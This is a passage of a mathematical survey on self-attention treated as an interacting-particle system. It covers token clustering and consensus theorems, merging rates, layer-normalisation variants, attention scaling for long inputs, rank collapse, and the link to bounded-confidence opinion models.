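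Łojasiewicz's theorem excludes this for analytic energies. Let $\delta$ be the energy that the tokens have still to gain before they reach a limiting level. Near a resting configuration at that level, the theorem gives constants $C$ and $c > 1$ such that

$$\delta \le C\,\|\nabla E\|^{c}.$$

Up to constant factors, the tokens under USA move at speed $\|\nabla E\|$ and gain energy at rate $\|\nabla E\|^2$. They therefore travel a distance of $1/\|\nabla E\|$ per unit of energy gained, which is at most $(C/\delta)^{1/c}$. Since $1/c < 1$, the integral of this bound stays finite as $\delta$ falls to zero, so the tokens travel a finite total distance and converge to a single configuration.

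### A way up from every other resting point

At an equilibrium, the total pull on each token is either zero or parallel to the token's own vector. Consensus is one equilibrium, but there are many others, such as tokens spaced evenly around an equator or split between two opposite poles. Criscitiello and colleagues considered moving all the tokens towards the same random point, and used this to show that every non-consensus equilibrium has a direction in which the interaction energy increases.

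Draw a vector $\gamma$ whose $d$ entries are independent standard normal numbers, and give token $i$ the velocity $v_i = P_{x_i}\gamma$. Write $c_{ij} = x_i\cdot x_j$ for the similarity of two tokens. If each token follows a great circle, the second derivative of their similarity is

$$2\,v_i\cdot v_j - \big(\|v_i\|^2 + \|v_j\|^2\big)\,c_{ij}.$$

Averaged over all choices of $\gamma$, $\|v_i\|^2$ equals $d-1$ and $v_i\cdot v_j$ equals $d - 2 + c_{ij}^2$. The average second derivative is therefore

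$$2\,(1-c_{ij})(d-2-c_{ij}).$$

When $d \ge 3$, the last factor is at least $1 - c_{ij}$, so the expression is positive for every pair of tokens that do not coincide. The energy is an increasing, convex function of the similarities, and convexity can only add to the upward curvature. So unless the tokens are already at consensus, the average curvature over all directions is positive. At least one direction must then have positive curvature, and moving the tokens that way can increase the energy.

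The averaging does not show in which direction the tokens leave or how fast. With β = 20 and three equal groups of tokens at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the fastest-growing disturbance under USA takes about 1,400 units of time to grow by a factor of $e$.

### Starts that never reach consensus

Some starting positions lead to other resting points. For example, three tokens placed exactly at the corners of an equilateral triangle never move. By the centre-stable manifold theorem, the starting positions from which tokens converge to a resting point with an uphill direction lie on surfaces of lower dimension, which have zero volume.

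Rotating one resting point gives another, so the resting points are not isolated, and ruling them out one by one is not enough. Markdahl and colleagues used a result that handles a continuum of unstable points at once. It requires every path to converge to a single point, because otherwise the starting points of paths that keep drifting could fill a positive volume. The energy alone does not guarantee this convergence, so the proof also needs Łojasiewicz's theorem.

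### Why the argument breaks on the circle

For $d = 2$ the averaged second derivative is $-2c_{ij}(1-c_{ij})$, which is negative for any two distinct tokens less than 90° apart. The convexity of the exponential helps a little. With its contribution included, a pair adds to the average curvature of the energy in proportion to

$$e^{\beta c_{ij}}\,(1-c_{ij})\,\big[\beta(1-c_{ij}^2) - c_{ij}\big].$$

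However large β is, the bracket still tends to −1 as two tokens approach each other. At β = 4 it is negative for pairs closer than 28°, which is the spring-like range $\tau$ from the proofs for the circle. If enough tokens have close neighbours, the sum can be negative, and the averaging argument is then inconclusive. This is why the circle needed the finer criterion of Polyanskiy and colleagues.

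An example in Markdahl and colleagues shows how the extra dimension helps agents reach consensus. Six agents stand 60° apart on the equator of a sphere, and each interacts only with its two neighbours, with weight 1. If a disturbance keeps them on the equator, they return to even spacing, as they would on a circle. If it lifts all six slightly towards the north pole, their height grows like $e^t$ at first, and they eventually meet at the pole. If it lifts every other agent slightly and lowers the rest by the same amount, the heights shrink like $e^{-3t}$. Lifting them together leads to consensus because the circles of latitude get shorter towards the pole, which brings neighbours closer together.

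### Tokens in one hemisphere

The consensus theorem gives no rate. Geshkovski and colleagues obtained one for tokens that start in an open hemisphere, which means that some vector $w$ satisfies $w\cdot x_i > 0$ for every $i$. In that case, for any β > 0 and any $d \ge 2$, there are a point $x^*$ and positive constants $C$ and $\lambda$ such that

$$\|x_i(t) - x^*\| \le C e^{-\lambda t} \quad\text{for all } i.$$

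To see why, treat $w$ as the north pole and follow the lowest token. If this is token $i$, its height changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(w\cdot x_i) = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\big[w\cdot x_j - (x_i\cdot x_j)(w\cdot x_i)\big] \;\ge\; (w\cdot x_i)\sum_j A_{ij}(1 - x_i\cdot x_j) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The first inequality holds because every other token is at least as high as the lowest one. So the lowest token never sinks, and no token leaves the hemisphere. The lowest token's height is bounded above, so the last sum must shrink to zero, which forces the tokens together.

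The argument uses only that the weights are positive, so it also works for USA and for arbitrary fixed query and key matrices. It requires $V = I$, because otherwise the other tokens no longer pull token $i$ towards themselves.

The proof guarantees a rate of only about $1/(2ne^{2\beta})$. For 1,000 tokens at β = 4, this gives a timescale of about six million units. The final approach to consensus is much faster. Once the tokens are close together, all attention weights are nearly $1/n$, and under SA the remaining distances shrink by a factor of $e$ per unit of time.

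Random tokens meet the hemisphere condition with probability 1 when $d \ge n$. They are then almost surely linearly independent, so the $n$ equations $w\cdot x_i = 1$ have a solution $w$. This covers ALBERT XLarge, which takes 512 or 1,024 tokens with thousands of entries each.

When there are more tokens than entries, a formula of Wendel gives the probability that random tokens share a hemisphere:

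$$2^{-(n-1)}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

This probability is 1/2 when $n = 2d$ and falls rapidly as $n$ grows further. For $d = 512$ and $n = 1536$ it is below $10^{-38}$. For long inputs with randomly placed tokens, the lemma therefore almost never applies at the start. It applies only later, once the tokens have entered a common hemisphere. They must do so at some point on their way to consensus, but the theorem does not bound how long that takes.

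### A density of tokens

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, showed that the escape argument still holds when a density replaces the list of tokens. For $d \ge 3$ and every β > 0, they proved that the only local maxima of the energy are distributions concentrated at a single point.

The convergence argument for finitely many tokens does not extend to densities. Suppose a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the tokens sits at one pole and the rest at the opposite pole. Opposite tokens exert no sideways pull on each other, so this is a resting state. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, these states come arbitrarily close to consensus, yet each has a different energy. Łojasiewicz's inequality would force all resting states near consensus to have the same energy, so it cannot hold for densities. With $n$ tokens, the smallest possible share is $1/n$, which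 keeps such states at a distance from consensus. Densities also lack a counterpart of the centre-stable manifold theorem to show that exceptional initial conditions are negligible.

The same difficulty arises in the normalised model. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (Burger, Kabri and colleagues, 2025) proves that the SA density follows a gradient ascent of the interaction energy under a modified distance. But it establishes long-time convergence to resting states only along selected sequences of times, which does not rule out that the density never settles.

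Chen and colleagues nevertheless proved consensus with a rate for USA when β is small. The starting density must be square-integrable, and its average must not be zero:

$$R_0 = \Big\|\int x\,d\mu_0(x)\Big\| > 0.$$

Then there are positive constants $\beta_0$, $C_0$ and $T_0$, all of which depend on the starting density, such that whenever $|\beta| < \beta_0$ the tokens converge to some point $x_\infty$ with

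$$W_2(\mu_t, \delta_{x_\infty}) \le C_0\,e^{-t/100} \quad\text{for } t > T_0.$$

Here $W_2$ is the root-mean-square distance of the tokens from $x_\infty$. The condition on the average is natural because at β = 0 the motion depends only on the average, so a density with $R_0 = 0$ is stationary. The uniform density is stationary at every β, by symmetry.

The proof treats the model as a slightly disturbed Kuramoto model on the sphere. Unlike at β = 0, the order parameter can fall when β > 0. For small β, Chen and colleagues showed that it almost increases and that the mass on the far side of the sphere shrinks exponentially, so nearly all the tokens gather in a small cap. For tokens within an angle $\alpha$ of some point, they proved that

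$$E_{\max} - E \;\le\; 10\,e^{-\beta}\,\frac{dE}{dt} \qquad\text{if } 10\,(1+\sqrt{\beta})\tan\alpha \le 1.$$

The missing energy then decays at a rate of at least $e^\beta/10$, which gives exponential convergence. This inequality holds for any β ≥ 0, and its rate does not fall as tokens are added, unlike the bound from the hemisphere lemma. However, the cap's angle is only 5.7° at β = 0 and 1.9° at β = 4.

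The global rate is also slow compared with the depth of a real network. After time $T_0$, the bound takes another 230 time units to fall by a factor of ten.

### Two clusters at large β

The result does not extend to all β. Chen and colleagues constructed a density on the circle that never reaches consensus at β = 100. One third of the tokens form a narrow symmetric bump around 0°, and two thirds form another around 180°, each extending less than 0.6° to either side. The average of the tokens has length about 1/3, so the condition $R_0 > 0$ holds.

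At β = 100, tokens interact strongly only within about 6° of each other. The weight between two tokens in the same bump is about $10^{87}$ times the weight between tokens in different bumps, so each bump contracts towards its own centre. The two centres are exactly opposite, so they do not pull each other sideways. The density converges to two points, with one third of the tokens at one and two thirds at the other.

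This does not contradict the theorem for finitely many tokens. Draw a million tokens at random from the same density. Each bump still collapses almost at once, but chance differences leave the two groups about $10^{-5}$ radians away from being exactly opposite. If $\eta$ denotes this small angle, USA gives

$$\frac{d\eta}{dt} \approx e^{-\beta}\,\eta.$$

The angle grows by a factor of $e$ every $e^{100}$ units of time, so the groups merge after roughly $3\times 10^{44}$ units. Drawing more tokens makes the initial angle smaller, which delays the merger, but the delay grows only in proportion to the logarithm of $n$. For the density itself, the angle is exactly zero, so the groups never merge.

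The failure of consensus in this example depends on perfect symmetry, much as the exceptional initial conditions in the finite theorem do. Without that symmetry, the groups still take an extremely long time to merge because of the factor $e^\beta$, which affects any two well-separated, nearly opposite groups.

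## How fast tokens merge when all angles are equal

The consensus theorems for spheres guarantee that tokens merge, but they give no useful estimate of how long this takes. We can calculate the time in the special case where every pair of tokens starts with the same cosine, so that $x_i\cdot x_j = \rho$ whenever $i \ne j$. Under SA and USA, the cosines then stay equal to each other, so a single equation for $\rho$ describes the whole system.

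### One equation for every pair

The angles between tokens stay equal because of symmetry. A reflection of the space can swap any two tokens without moving the others, and the dynamics are the same after the swap.

The cosine of tokens $i$ and $k$ changes because both of them move. Each contributes the same amount, so $d\rho/dt = 2\,x_k\cdot dx_i/dt$. Token $j$ adds to this product its coefficient times

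$$x_j\cdot x_k - (x_i\cdot x_j)(x_i\cdot x_k).$$

This is 0 for $j = i$, $1-\rho^2$ for $j = k$ and $\rho - \rho^2$ for each of the other $n-2$ tokens. The sum is $(1-\rho)((n-1)\rho+1)$, and all the tokens that contribute to it have the same coefficient. Geshkovski and colleagues derived the resulting equation for tokens at right angles, and Rigollet states it for any starting cosine from 0 to 1:

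$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{2e^{\beta\rho}(1-\rho)\big((n-1)\rho+1\big)}{e^{\beta}+(n-1)e^{\beta\rho}} \quad\text{(SA)},$$

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{2}{n}\,e^{\beta\rho}(1-\rho)\big((n-1)\rho+1\big)\quad\text{(USA)}.$$

Near consensus, let $\varepsilon = 1-\rho$ be the remaining gap. The last bracket is then close to $n$ and every exponential is close to $e^\beta$, which leaves

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}\approx -2\varepsilon \quad\text{(SA)}, \qquad \frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}\approx -2e^{\beta}\varepsilon \quad\text{(USA)}.$$

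The final rate is therefore 2 for SA, whatever β is, and $2e^\beta$ for USA. The squared distance between two tokens is $2\varepsilon$, so the distance shrinks at half these rates.

At the start, β matters for SA as well. At $\rho = 0$ the SA speed is $2/(e^\beta + n - 1)$, which falls quickly as β grows, while the USA speed is $2/n$ for every β. For 32 tokens that start at right angles, integrating the two equations gives these times:

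| β | Initial speed of ρ, SA | Time to ρ = 0.999, SA | Time to ρ = 0.999, USA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 0.00025 | 179 | 0.69 |

As β increases, tokens merge more slowly under SA and faster under USA. At β = 9 and $\rho = 0$, each token under SA gives 99.6% of its attention to itself, which has no effect because a token cannot pull itself sideways. USA does not normalise attention weights, so the pull from the other tokens only gets stronger as they come closer.

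At β = 9, the cosine takes about 140 of the 179 units to reach 0.1, by which point the angle between tokens has narrowed only from 90 to 84 degrees. It rises from 0.5 to 0.999 in about 4 units. If one layer counts as one unit, the cosine would still be below 0.01 after 24 layers.

### Random tokens in many dimensions

All pairs among $n$ tokens can have the same cosine $\rho$, with $0 \le \rho < 1$, only if $d \ge n$. Random tokens come close to this when $d$ is large, because the cosine of two random unit vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. The standard deviation is 0.35 for $d = 8$, 0.09 for $d = 128$ and 0.03 for $d = 1024$. Its effect on attention depends on β. At β = 9, a cosine one standard deviation above zero multiplies the attention weight by about 24 if $d = 8$, but by only 1.3 if $d = 1024$.

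Geshkovski and colleagues proved that for large enough $d$, the cosines of random tokens under SA stay close to the solution of the equal-angle equation at all times, with probability at least $1 - 2n^2 d^{-1/64}$. The theorem is of little use at realistic sizes, because for 32 tokens this bound is negative until $d$ exceeds $2^{704}$.

Their simulations are better evidence. For 32 tokens and a grid of values of β and $t$, they ran SA from 1,024 random starts and recorded how often the cosine between two tokens was at least 0.999. The equal-angle equation predicts a sharp boundary in the resulting diagram, passing through the SA times in the table. At $d = 8$ the boundary is blurry, with a wide region where some pairs have merged and others have not. It sharpens at $d = 128$, and at $d = 1024$ it matches the prediction. The equation works well for random tokens in many dimensions, at least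 when there are few tokens compared with $d$ and the matrices are the identity.

### Post-LN and Pre-LN

The final rate of 2 assumes that each layer rescales the tokens after adding the attention output, as the original transformer does. Engineers call this Post-LN. Under Pre-LN, the arrangement in GPT and LLaMA, tokens can change length, and longer tokens turn more slowly. With equal angles all tokens have the same length $r$, and Karagodin and colleagues found that it obeys

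$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{e^{\beta}+(n-1)\rho\, e^{\beta\rho}}{e^{\beta}+(n-1)e^{\beta\rho}}.$$

As $\rho$ approaches 1, so does the right side, because the tokens point in nearly the same direction and each layer adds almost a full unit to their length. So $r$ grows like $t$, and the equation for the gap becomes $d\varepsilon/dt \approx -2\varepsilon/t$. The gap therefore shrinks like $1/t^2$, compared with $e^{-2t}$ under Post-LN. In the late phase, reducing the gap a hundredfold takes about 2.3 more units of time under Post-LN, while under Pre-LN $t$ has to grow tenfold, for example from 10 to 100.

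A network cannot distinguish tokens once they have merged, a failure known as representation collapse. Pre-LN delays this collapse, which may help explain why Pre-LN suits deep networks.

Karagodin and colleagues also proved the two late rates without assuming equal angles, for $V = I$ and fairly general query and key matrices. But their theorem requires all the tokens to start in a very narrow cone. For 1,000 tokens at β = 4, they must start within about 0.002 degrees of each other, so the theorem covers only the very end of the process. In their simulations with random weight matrices, Post-LN again collapsed the tokens faster than Pre-LN. But tokens in real networks with random weights grow in length like $\sqrt t$, not like $t$, a mismatch that Karagodin and colleagues list among their model's limitations. If the length were $\sqrt{t+1}$, the gap would shrink like $e^{-4\sqrt t}$, which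 is slower than in Post-LN but faster than in Pre-LN.

Normalisation can change the early speed too. Peri-LN rescales both the input and the output of attention to length 1. When tokens are nearly at right angles, their average is short, so rescaling the output lengthens the step. For 32 tokens at β = 1, the initial speed rises from 0.059 to 0.32, while the late gap still shrinks like $1/t^2$. Karagodin and colleagues recommend Peri-LN for this combination, although they did not train a model to test it.

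### Long inputs

With β fixed, a longer input dilutes each token's attention to itself. Once $n$ is much larger than $e^\beta$, the SA equation becomes

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} \approx 2(1-\rho)\Big(\rho+\frac1n\Big),$$

and β drops out. This is the equation for β = 0, so with equal angles and a long enough input, attention behaves like the Kuramoto model on a sphere. The final rate stays at 2, but the long wait that a large β causes at the start disappears.

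To keep attention selective, β has to grow with $n$. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, studied the choice $\beta = \gamma\log n$ for a single layer. It turns exponentials into powers of $n$. A token's score for itself becomes $n^{\gamma}$, and its scores for all the others add up to about $n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. The larger power wins as $n$ grows, and the two are equal at

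$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

Let $w$ be the share that a token gives itself, and leave out the residual connection for now. The layer's output for token $i$ is then nearly $w\,x_i + (1-w)\,m$, where $m$ is the average of all the tokens. For large $n$, both $m\cdot m$ and $x_i\cdot m$ are close to $\rho$, so the cosine between two outputs is

$$\rho_{\text{out}} = \frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)\,w^2}.$$

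Below the threshold, $w$ tends to 0 and one layer moves all the tokens to the same direction. Above it, $w$ tends to 1 and the layer leaves the tokens unchanged. At the threshold, each token gives half its attention to itself, and the output cosine is $4\rho/(1+3\rho)$. For $\rho = 0.5$, the threshold is $\gamma = 2$ and the output cosine there is 0.8.

The transition is sharp only in the limit of infinitely many tokens. With a million tokens and $\rho = 0.5$, the output cosine is 0.999 at $\gamma = 1.5$, 0.90 at $\gamma = 1.9$ and 0.52 at $\gamma = 2.5$.

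The threshold also depends on the cosine between the tokens, so it is hard for a network to stay at the threshold. At $\gamma = 2$, the first layer raises the cosine from 0.5 to 0.8, which makes the next layer's threshold 5. That layer is far below its threshold and merges the tokens completely.

A residual connection reduces this effect. If the layer adds its output to tokens of length 1, the cosine rises from 0.5 to 0.8 below the threshold and to 0.64 at the threshold, and stays at 0.5 above it.

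Chen and colleagues showed that the logarithmic scale still holds when the cosines vary within a fixed range from $\rho_1$ to $\rho_2$. All the angles contract if the coefficient of the logarithm is below $1/(1-\rho_1)$, and they stay the same if it is above $1/(1-\rho_2)$. In between, a token can attend to a small group of similar tokens, as a useful attention layer should. This is impossible when all angles are equal, because no token has closer neighbours than any other. In their simulations of a single layer, the transition is sharp at $d = 512$ and gradual at $d = 2$.

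### How fast β should grow

Several long-context models and methods already scale attention scores with the input length $n$. Qwen, SWAN-GPT and Scalable-Softmax use a factor proportional to $\log n$, and YaRN uses $(\log n)^2$. Chen and colleagues present their theorem as a justification for this practice, including YaRN's choice. The theorem fits the first three better, because in the equal-angle model a factor of $(\log n)^2$ exceeds any threshold of the form $\gamma\log n$ once $n$ is large enough, and attention would then stop mixing the tokens.

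Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, replaced the assumption about angles with a count. For one token's list of scores, let $N(s)$ be the number of scores within $s$ of the highest, including the highest itself. The critical β is of the order of

$$\Lambda = \max_{s>0}\frac{\log N(s)}{s}.$$

If β is much smaller than $\Lambda$, the top scores get nearly equal weights, and if β is much larger, nearly all the weight goes to one token. With equal angles, every other token's score is $1-\rho$ below the top score, so $\Lambda = \log n/(1-\rho)$, which is the threshold of Chen and colleagues. If the scores are independent Gaussian random numbers, the gap between the top score and the bulk grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$, and so does the critical β.

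Hayase and Karakida also estimated the exponent $\xi$ in $\beta \propto (\log n)^\xi$ from the attention scores of real models. For Qwen-7B-Chat, on inputs two and four times its training length, the estimates were about 2.3 and 1.75, close to the values that gave the best predictions, 2.5 and 2. For a small GPT model that learned its own β at each length, the estimates were between 0.5 and 0.7, compared with fitted values of about 0.4. So $\log n$ was not the best choice for either model. These exponents come from a narrow range of $\log n$, which grows by only 15% between 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, while its square grows by 33%.

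Random tokens in a fixed number of dimensions follow yet another law. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, considered one query and $n$ tokens drawn at random from the sphere. Attention with inverse temperature β mainly reaches tokens within a distance of about $1/\sqrt\beta$ of the query. Such a region holds a share of the tokens proportional to $\beta^{-(d-1)/2}$, so it contains about one token when

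$$\beta \approx n^{2/(d-1)}.$$

For $d = 3$ this means β must grow in proportion to $n$, and for $d = 5$ like $\sqrt n$. Bruno and colleagues see no conflict with the logarithmic laws, because the required growth of β depends on how the competing scores are distributed. Their law applies when the input is long enough to contain tokens very close to the query. Among a million random tokens with $d = 512$, the closest typically has a cosine of only about 0.2 with the query, so the law would not yet apply. It could still be relevant if real tokens lie near a surface of much lower dimension, which their theorems also cover.

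In practice, the benefit of scaling seems to depend on the task. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), logarithmic scaling raised accuracy at 16,000 tokens from 99% to 100% for finding a single fact in a long text, from 92% to 98% for finding the one fact among several that matches a given key, and from 17% to 19% for tracking the values of variables. *AdaRoPE* (2026) adds that attention heads with different tasks need different scaling as the input grows, so a single factor for the whole network is at best a compromise.

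## Bounded-confidence opinion models and attention

In models of opinion formation, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's. The earliest models keep the weights fixed, and a transformer without residual connections behaves much like them. Later models give more weight to similar opinions, as attention does, and the attention weights in the SA dynamics are a special case of one of these later models' rules. However, many opinion models cut off all influence beyond some distance, whereas softmax only weakens it, and this difference determines whether separate groups can last for ever.

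### Averaging with fixed weights

The psychologist John French in 1956 and the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974 studied the simplest case. Each of $n$ people holds an opinion $x_i$, a number, and updates it in rounds:

$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; \sum_{j=1}^n A_{ij}\,x_j.$$

The weight $A_{ij}$ is the trust that person $i$ places in person $j$. Each person's weights sum to 1 and never change.

Suppose two people repeatedly update their opinions by taking a weighted average of both. The first gives weight 0.8 to their own opinion and 0.2 to the other's, while the second gives 0.6 to their own and 0.4 to the first's. Their disagreement shrinks to 40% of its previous size in each round. If they start at 0 and 1, they converge to 1/3, which is closer to the first person's starting opinion because the first gives less weight to the other.

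Consensus can fail because two groups ignore each other and keep their separate opinions, or because two people copy each other and swap opinions for ever. Neither can happen if, after some number of rounds $k$, at least one person's starting opinion influences everybody. Let $\delta > 0$ be the smallest weight that this opinion then has in anyone's average. Everyone's new opinion gives at least this weight to the same starting opinion, so the gap between the highest and lowest opinions is multiplied by at most $1-\delta$ every $k$ rounds. The condition is also necessary for consensus from every set of starting opinions.

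### Attention without residual connections

If a layer has no residual connection, feed-forward network or normalisation, its update is $x_i \leftarrow \sum_j A_{ij} V x_j$. This averages the tokens and then applies the same matrix $V$ to each result. With fixed weights, the averaging would shrink the differences between tokens by a roughly constant factor per layer.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that attention can shrink them much faster, because it computes the weights from the tokens themselves. Write each token as $x_i = m + r_i$, where $m$ is the average token and $r_i$ is small. The score of token $j$ for token $i$ is then

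$$Qx_i\cdot Kx_j = Qm\cdot Km + Qr_i\cdot Km + Qm\cdot Kr_j + Qr_i\cdot Kr_j.$$

The first two terms are the same for every $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. The third is the same for every $i$, so it affects every token's weights in the same way. Only the last term makes the weights differ between tokens. It is a product of two deviations, so if the deviations have size $\varepsilon$, the weights differ by about $\varepsilon^2$. Averaging deviations of size $\varepsilon$ with these weights then produces outputs that differ by about $\varepsilon^3$.

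Over $L$ layers with one head this gives

$$D_L \;\le\; b^{(3^L-1)/2}\, D_0^{\,3^L},$$

where $D$ measures how far the tokens deviate from a common vector and $b$ depends on the size of the learned matrices. With $b = 1$ and $D_0 = 0.1$, the bound is $10^{-3}$ after one layer, $10^{-9}$ after two and $10^{-27}$ after three. Identical tokens, written as the rows of a matrix, have rank 1, so researchers call this effect rank collapse. It is doubly exponential in depth because the exponent itself triples with each layer. The bound shrinks only if $\sqrt{b}\,D_0 < 1$, so it does not cover tokens that start far apart or large learned matrices.

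Experiments suggest that the collapse is more widespread than the theorem guarantees. Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet and ran them on excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. In all three, the tokens rapidly became nearly identical, both before and after training.

Residual connections add routes through the network that skip some or all of the attention layers. Dong and colleagues isolated individual routes in small trained transformers and measured how well each performed alone. On a memorisation task, routes through a single attention layer reached an accuracy above 0.8, while long routes did little better than guessing. The researchers concluded that a transformer behaves like a collection of shallow networks.

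Their proof that residual connections protect the tokens shows only that some choices of matrices prevent collapse, for example $V = 0$, where attention does nothing. Under the SA dynamics, which include a residual connection but have $V = I$, the tokens still reach consensus, although they approach it only exponentially fast at the end. A residual connection alone therefore cannot guarantee that tokens stay apart. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that residual connections obstruct the collapse in generic cases, but also cites a result that they prevent the harmful effects of collapse only when combined with large weights.

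*Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) recounts later work by Noci and colleagues, who showed that once the tokens become identical, the gradient of the query matrix vanishes, so training can no longer correct the matrix. Other researchers found that masks that let each token attend to only a few others slow this collapse.

Researchers disagree about whether layer normalisation helps prevent rank collapse. Dong and colleagues argued that it plays no role, because rescaling cannot raise the rank of a matrix. But rescaling can enlarge small differences that attention has left behind. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* reports a later proof that attention with layer normalisation can settle at any rank from 1 to the maximum. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* accepts that layer normalisation protects feed-forward networks from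 collapse but argues that it does not protect attention. It also describes a separate collapse within a single layer as the input gets longer, which resembles the merging below the critical β in the equal-angle model.

### Listening only to similar opinions

In the late 1990s Ulrich Krause replaced the fixed weights with weights that depend on the current opinions. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, which Krause later explored in simulations with Rainer Hegselmann, people average only those opinions that lie within a distance $c$ of their own:

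$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i} x_j, \qquad N_i = \{\,j : |x_j - x_i| \le c\,\}.$$

Here $|N_i|$ is the number of people in $N_i$, which always includes person $i$. The distance $c$ is the confidence bound, and models with such a bound are called bounded-confidence models. The Vietnamese textbook *Dieu khien he da tac tu* (2026) describes this model as the French–DeGroot model with a weight matrix that changes with the opinions.

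Take five people with opinions 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and let $c = 0.2$:

- The people at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 are all within 0.2 of each other, and the next opinion is at least 0.3 away. All three move to their average, 0.1.
- The people at 0.5 and 0.6 hear only each other and move to 0.55.

After one round there are two groups, at 0.1 and 0.55. They are 0.45 apart, so neither hears the other, and nothing moves again.

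The Deffuant–Weisbuch model uses the same bound, but people meet in random pairs. If their opinions are within $c$ of each other, both move to the midpoint, and otherwise neither moves. With the same five people, the two sides never interact, because averaging keeps each side's opinions within their original range. A meeting does not change the sum of the two opinions, so each side converges to its own average, again 0.1 and 0.55. This usually takes infinitely many meetings, whereas the Hegselmann–Krause model always stops after finitely many rounds (Lorenz, 2007, *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*).

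### How many groups form

The number of groups depends on how widely the opinions spread compared with $c$. If we measure opinions in units of $c$, people hear others within a distance of 1. Blondel, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *On Krause's multi-agent consensus model with state-dependent connectivity (Extended version)*, proved that the final groups are at least 1 apart in these units. Opinions that start on an interval of length $L$ can therefore form at most $L+1$ groups, with $L$ rounded up.

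The proof tracks the lowest opinion. People never overtake each other, so the lowest opinion can only rise, and it converges to some limit. If the next person up stayed in contact with the lowest group without joining it, they would keep pulling the group upwards, past its limit. So they must either join the group or lose contact with it. Once two neighbours are out of reach, they stay out of reach, because neither side can pull the other closer. The same argument then applies to everyone who remains.

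In simulations, groups are much further apart than this minimum. When Blondel and colleagues started thousands of people at evenly spaced opinions, the groups ended up about 2.2 apart, and a second group appeared only when $L$ exceeded about 5.1. For opinions between 0 and 1, that means $c$ below about 0.196, close to Lorenz's consensus threshold of 0.19. They proved a weaker result, that a single group forms for $L$ up to about 3.83.

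Part of the explanation for the wide spacing is that groups closer together are fragile. Suppose a newcomer with very little weight lands between two groups of different sizes and hears both. In the next round the newcomer moves close to the weighted average of the two positions. If both groups are still within reach, the newcomer stays between them and draws them together until they merge, however small the newcomer's weight. Blondel and colleagues showed that two groups are safe from this only if their distance is greater than

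$$1 + \frac{\text{weight of the smaller group}}{\text{weight of the larger group}},$$

or at least 2 if the groups have equal weight. A group can thus settle 1.5 away from another that is three times as heavy, but not from one of its own size.

Such bridges can also act slowly. In simulations with one value of $c$ per run, Lorenz found that two groups form when $c$ is just below the threshold, but that over a range of even smaller $c$ everyone agrees again, very slowly. The slowest run took 21,431 rounds. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) likewise calls the transition from many groups to consensus irregular and non-monotonic.

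No one has proved why the value is 2.2. In the linear stability analysis in *Noisy Hegselmann-Krause Systems* (2015), the pattern that grows fastest from a uniform spread of opinions has peaks 2.29 apart. The best-known conjecture is only that the gaps are about 2 when there are very many people.

*The 2R-Conjecture for the Hegselmann–Krause Model* (Dey, Etesami and Gopalan, 2025) offers a proof that the average gap between the final groups tends to 2, but its formula fails in a simple case. When people start at random positions with $\lambda$ people per unit of length, the formula gives an average gap of $2 + 1/\lambda$, which is 12 at $\lambda = 0.1$. At that density, groups that start out of contact are on average only about 11 apart. These groups can never merge, so the final average gap cannot be larger than that. The conjecture is therefore still open.

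The spacing also depends on how densely the opinions start out. *The Hegselmann-Krause dynamics for equally spaced agents* (2014) proves that when neighbours start exactly 1 apart, a group of three breaks away from each end every five rounds, so the groups end up about 3 apart on average.

These guarantees rely on opinions lying on a line. People spaced evenly around a circle stay where they are even if they hear their neighbours, because the pulls from the two sides cancel. This resembles the rings of oscillators that get stuck without synchronising.

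### Krause's equation and softmax

The continuous-time version of Krause's model makes the link with attention explicit. It allows any non-negative weighting function $\phi$ in place of the cut-off:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_{j=1}^n \frac{\phi(s_{ij})}{S_i}\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad S_i = \phi(s_{i1}) + \dots + \phi(s_{in}),$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the squared distance between opinions $i$ and $j$. Person $i$ thus gives person $j$ the weight $\phi(s_{ij})/S_i$.

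If $\phi$ equals 1 up to $c^2$ and 0 beyond, an Euler step of length 1 gives the Hegselmann–Krause model.

Tokens on the unit sphere satisfy $\|x_i-x_j\|^2 = 2 - 2\,x_i\cdot x_j$, so

$$e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j} = e^{\beta}\,e^{-\beta\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2}.$$

The factor $e^\beta$ is the same for every pair, so it cancels when each token's weights are divided by their sum. The SA attention weights are therefore Krause's weights with $\phi(s) = e^{-\beta s/2}$, a Gaussian function of distance with width $1/\sqrt\beta$. The equations of motion differ only in the projection $P_{x_i}$, which keeps the tokens on the sphere.

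Both sets of weights sum to 1 for each person or token and are asymmetric. With opinions 0, 0.1 and 0.3 and $c = 0.2$, the person at 0 hears two opinions and gives weight 1/2 to the one at 0.1. The person at 0.1 hears all three and gives only 1/3 in return. The average opinion is therefore not conserved, and one round of the Hegselmann–Krause model lowers it from 0.133 to 0.128. The normaliser $Z_i$ has the same effect under SA, whereas the pulls are equal under USA, as in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model.

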